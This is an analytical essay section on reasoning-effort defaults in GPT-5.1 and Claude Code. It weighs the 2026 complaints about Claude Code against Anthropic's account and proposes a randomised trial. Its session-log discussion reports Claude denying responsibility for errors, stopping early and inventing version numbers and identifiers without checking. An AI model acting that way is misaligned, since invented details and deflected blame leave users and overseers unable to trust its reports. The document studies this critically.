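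A wider spread also doesn't prove better judgement, because lengthening some reasoning chains and shortening others at random would widen it too. The description calls the percentiles a measure of task difficulty, but OpenAI's text refers to the fastest and slowest tasks. If OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long the model took, the chart shows that long responses got longer, but not whether the hardest questions got the long responses.

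OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) attributes the change in how long GPT-5.1 thinks to an overhaul of how the company trained the model to think. When asked for a command that lists globally installed software packages, GPT-5.1 used about 50 tokens and GPT-5 used about 250, and both answered correctly. At high effort, GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-5 on five of nine benchmarks, lower on three and the same on one. Its score rose from 72.8% to 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, but fell from 81.1% to 77.9% on a simulated retail customer-service test. These benchmarks mostly contain demanding tasks, so they can't show whether GPT-5.1 lost accuracy on the easy requests where it cut its thinking most.

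Developers using GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API got no reasoning unless they asked for it, because the effort setting defaulted to "none". OpenAI recommended low or medium effort for more complex tasks, and high effort when reliability mattered more than speed. Developers can follow this advice to match effort to the stakes only if they know what the stakes are.

Later models kept the setting. *How LLM reasoning works*, a guide on a personal website, lists seven levels for GPT-5.6, from none to max, and gives medium as the default for GPT-5.5. Google's Gemini models have a similar control with up to four levels. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 used significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.2 to solve problems, but a lower token count can't show whether the model cut unnecessary reasoning or useful checking.

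### The dispute over Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its coding agent, with adaptive thinking and high effort as the defaults. Users then complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made it the default on 4 March.

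An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on a few. Suppose medium effort lowers the success rate by 1 point on 90% of tasks and by 10 points on the rest. The average loss is 1.9 points, which might suit most users, but a developer who works entirely on the harder tasks loses 10 points.

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". The complaint included an analysis of 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the analysis, as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* pointed out. The logs seem to have come from a single developer, benvanik (2026), though news reports credited the analysis to Laurenzo. The developer posted it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* with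 a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* quotes Laurenzo as writing that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences.

### What the session logs show

The clearest measure is how many files the model read per edit. The next table lists the weekly figures alongside Anthropic's changes.

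| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change during the week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | default effort falls from high to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | a bug starts to discard earlier reasoning |
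| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The share of edits made to files the model had not recently read also rose, from 6.2% before 13 February to 33.7% after 7 March. An agent that edits a file without reading it first has plausibly committed too soon, since reading it usually takes little effort and may reveal a reason to do something else.

It is hard to attribute most of the decline to the lower effort default, because the ratio had already fallen to about 3 before Anthropic changed that default. The ratio was also falling before adaptive thinking arrived, though the highest figure is the least reliable because the logs start on 30 January and cover at most three days of that week. The drop from 5.2 to 2.8 fits adaptive thinking better, but a new model arrived at about the same time.

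The developer's work also changed. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at once. In early March, he ran between five and more than ten, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and according to the analysis, part of that increase came from repeated attempts to fix bad work. The percentages also imply about 1,160 edits in the early period and about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Different projects may need different amounts of reading, so the comparison may partly reflect the change in work.

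The evidence of early stopping is weaker. The developer wrote a script that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?" and told the model to keep working when it found one. The script triggered 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that. But the developer had added each phrase in response to an incident, and the analysis suggests that the script wasn't needed earlier. If the script didn't exist before 8 March, the earlier count of zero isn't evidence that Claude stopped early less often then.

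Most of the matches also weren't about stopping. In the largest group, with 73 cases, the model denied responsibility for an error. The analysis lists 40 cases of asking permission to continue, 18 of premature stopping and 4 of using the session's length as an excuse. The listed categories add up to 149, not 173. The script would have flagged an accurate message that mentioned an "existing bug", so some matches may not have been failures.

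### Hidden thinking

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny. In early March, Claude Code had gradually stopped showing the model's thinking and saving it in the local logs. Cherny explained that this changed only the display, and suggested that Claude had mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking when it analysed the logs.

This objection applies to March but not to February, when the thinking was still visible. Each block of thinking also carries a signature, a string of characters whose length correlated with the length of the visible text at 0.971, so the analysis used signature length to estimate how long the hidden blocks were. The typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February. It was about 560 characters in the first five days of March and 600 after all the text was hidden.

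Cherny accepted that adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, and the lower effort default, which he dated to 3 March, could both have affected thinking depth. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February drop. The estimates hardly changed after the second change, although that doesn't rule out an effect. The visible text may also have been a summary rather than the full chain of thought, since Cherny said that hiding the thinking removed the need for summaries. If so, its length is an imperfect guide to how long the model thought.

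The analysis's author replied in the same discussion that the decline had continued at max effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings were used throughout, neither default can explain the problems in these logs. The author believed that Anthropic was secretly cutting thinking to about a tenth of its earlier depth, depending on how busy its computers were, but the analysis estimates a reduction to about a quarter.

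The evidence that thinking is cut at busy times is poor. After the text was hidden, estimated thinking was 17.7% shorter in the evening and at night than during working hours, the opposite of what users had suspected. The analysis's claim that thinking had become more variable is based on the ratio between the longest and shortest typical signatures for any hour, which rose from 2.6 to 8.8. But the longest value comes from only 13 blocks, recorded around 1 a.m. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio is again about 2.6.

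### The turns with no reasoning

The most direct evidence came from a different user, who sent Cherny five session transcripts. Cherny posted that he had confirmed from Anthropic's records that every request used high effort, so the lower default was not responsible. In several turns, Claude had invented details, including a version number for a payment service, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. Those turns contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the data pointed to adaptive thinking giving some turns too little reasoning.

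This comparison avoids several problems with the session logs, because the user, the model and the effort level stayed the same. But it still lacks a crucial figure, the share of *correct* turns that also had no reasoning. Suppose the model skips thinking on 60% of turns, and this has no effect on errors. The chance that three wrong turns all lack reasoning would then be 22% (0.6³). If the model skips thinking on 90% of turns, as it might in a long series of tool calls, the chance is 73%.

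Reasoning alone cannot work out an arbitrary code identifier, but thinking might still have helped if it had led the model to notice that it didn't know the identifier and look it up. A better test would rerun the same turns with thinking forced on, and record both whether the model checked the facts and whether it answered correctly.

Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off in the meantime, which gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. The user who had supplied the transcripts tried this and concluded that it wasn't the solution, reporting similarly poor results, including a session where Claude invented an answer without doing any research. Another user said turning it off made a huge difference, but couldn't provide the sessions. Neither user ran the same tasks with the feature on and off, so it isn't clear from their reports whether the change helped.

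### Anthropic's three causes

On 23 April, Anthropic attributed the complaints to three changes. Only one of them, the lower effort default, directly concerned how long the model thought. Anthropic had added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed at medium effort. After further complaints, it raised the default again on 7 April. Users now get extra high effort by default with Opus 4.7 and high effort with the other models.

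From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted old reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model could think for as long as before and still lose the reasoning behind its earlier decisions. It might then repeat work or make an edit that ignored something it had already found, which could look like hasty reasoning. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

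On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. The limit applied to the text users could see and didn't directly restrict the model's chain of thought. But models can also reason in their visible text, as the early-exit experiments found, so the limit may have removed some useful reasoning. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 later both scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

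InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms in the session analysis closely match these causes. The dates match much less well. The logs end on 1 April, before the word limit took effect, so it can't explain any of the symptoms, and the bug could have affected only the last week of logs. The lower default was in effect for most of March, but none of the changes was in effect in February.

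Anthropic's account also leaves out adaptive thinking, which Cherny had named as a likely cause in the five transcripts. A week earlier, the company had released Opus 4.7, which no longer supports fixed thinking budgets. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) reports that adaptive thinking had improved, particularly in being less prone to overthinking. Users had mostly complained that Opus 4.6 thought too little, so a reduction in overthinking doesn't show that Anthropic had solved that problem.

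### Why the complaints can't isolate the cause

These observations come from long projects with large codebases, where a mistake can waste hours of an engineer's time. Benchmarks seldom reproduce such projects. But nobody assigned users to effort levels at random, and the new model, adaptive thinking, the lower default and the hidden text all arrived within about five weeks. The reports also came from people who chose to complain. Users whose work went well had less reason to analyse their logs, and those who had read about a decline may have been quicker to notice mistakes.

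Some complaints don't fit Anthropic's explanation. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to max and still found Claude "extremely sloppy". In the Hacker News discussion, a developer who used Claude through a different coding tool also described a sharp decline, although Anthropic found that its API was unaffected. Either Anthropic missed a problem outside Claude Code, or some of these reports reflect ordinary variation and changed expectations. Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints from normal variation in feedback.

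Independent measurements didn't resolve this. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced security flaws in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These similar rates suggest a lasting weakness in security rather than a sudden decline.

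Some users suspected that Anthropic had reduced thinking because it was short of computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but denied that it deliberately made its models worse. A company may have a motive to save computation whether or not a particular change harmed its users, so we can't infer from the motive how much the change reduced accuracy.

In a study of coding agents, *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) credits higher effort with more reliable first attempts, although this study is also observational. The controlled comparisons described earlier give a better estimate of the effect of the effort setting, but only on benchmark tasks.

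A company could test whether skipping thinking causes errors by running a randomised trial on real work. In a small random share of the cases where the model was about to skip thinking, the product would make it think anyway. The company would then compare how often each group needed correction. If 5% of requests without thinking led to an error and thinking reduced this to 3%, about 1,500 requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Claude Code could collect that many quickly, since a single developer sent it more than 119,000 requests in a month. The company would also record the extra tokens and waiting time, so it could weigh them against the errors avoided.
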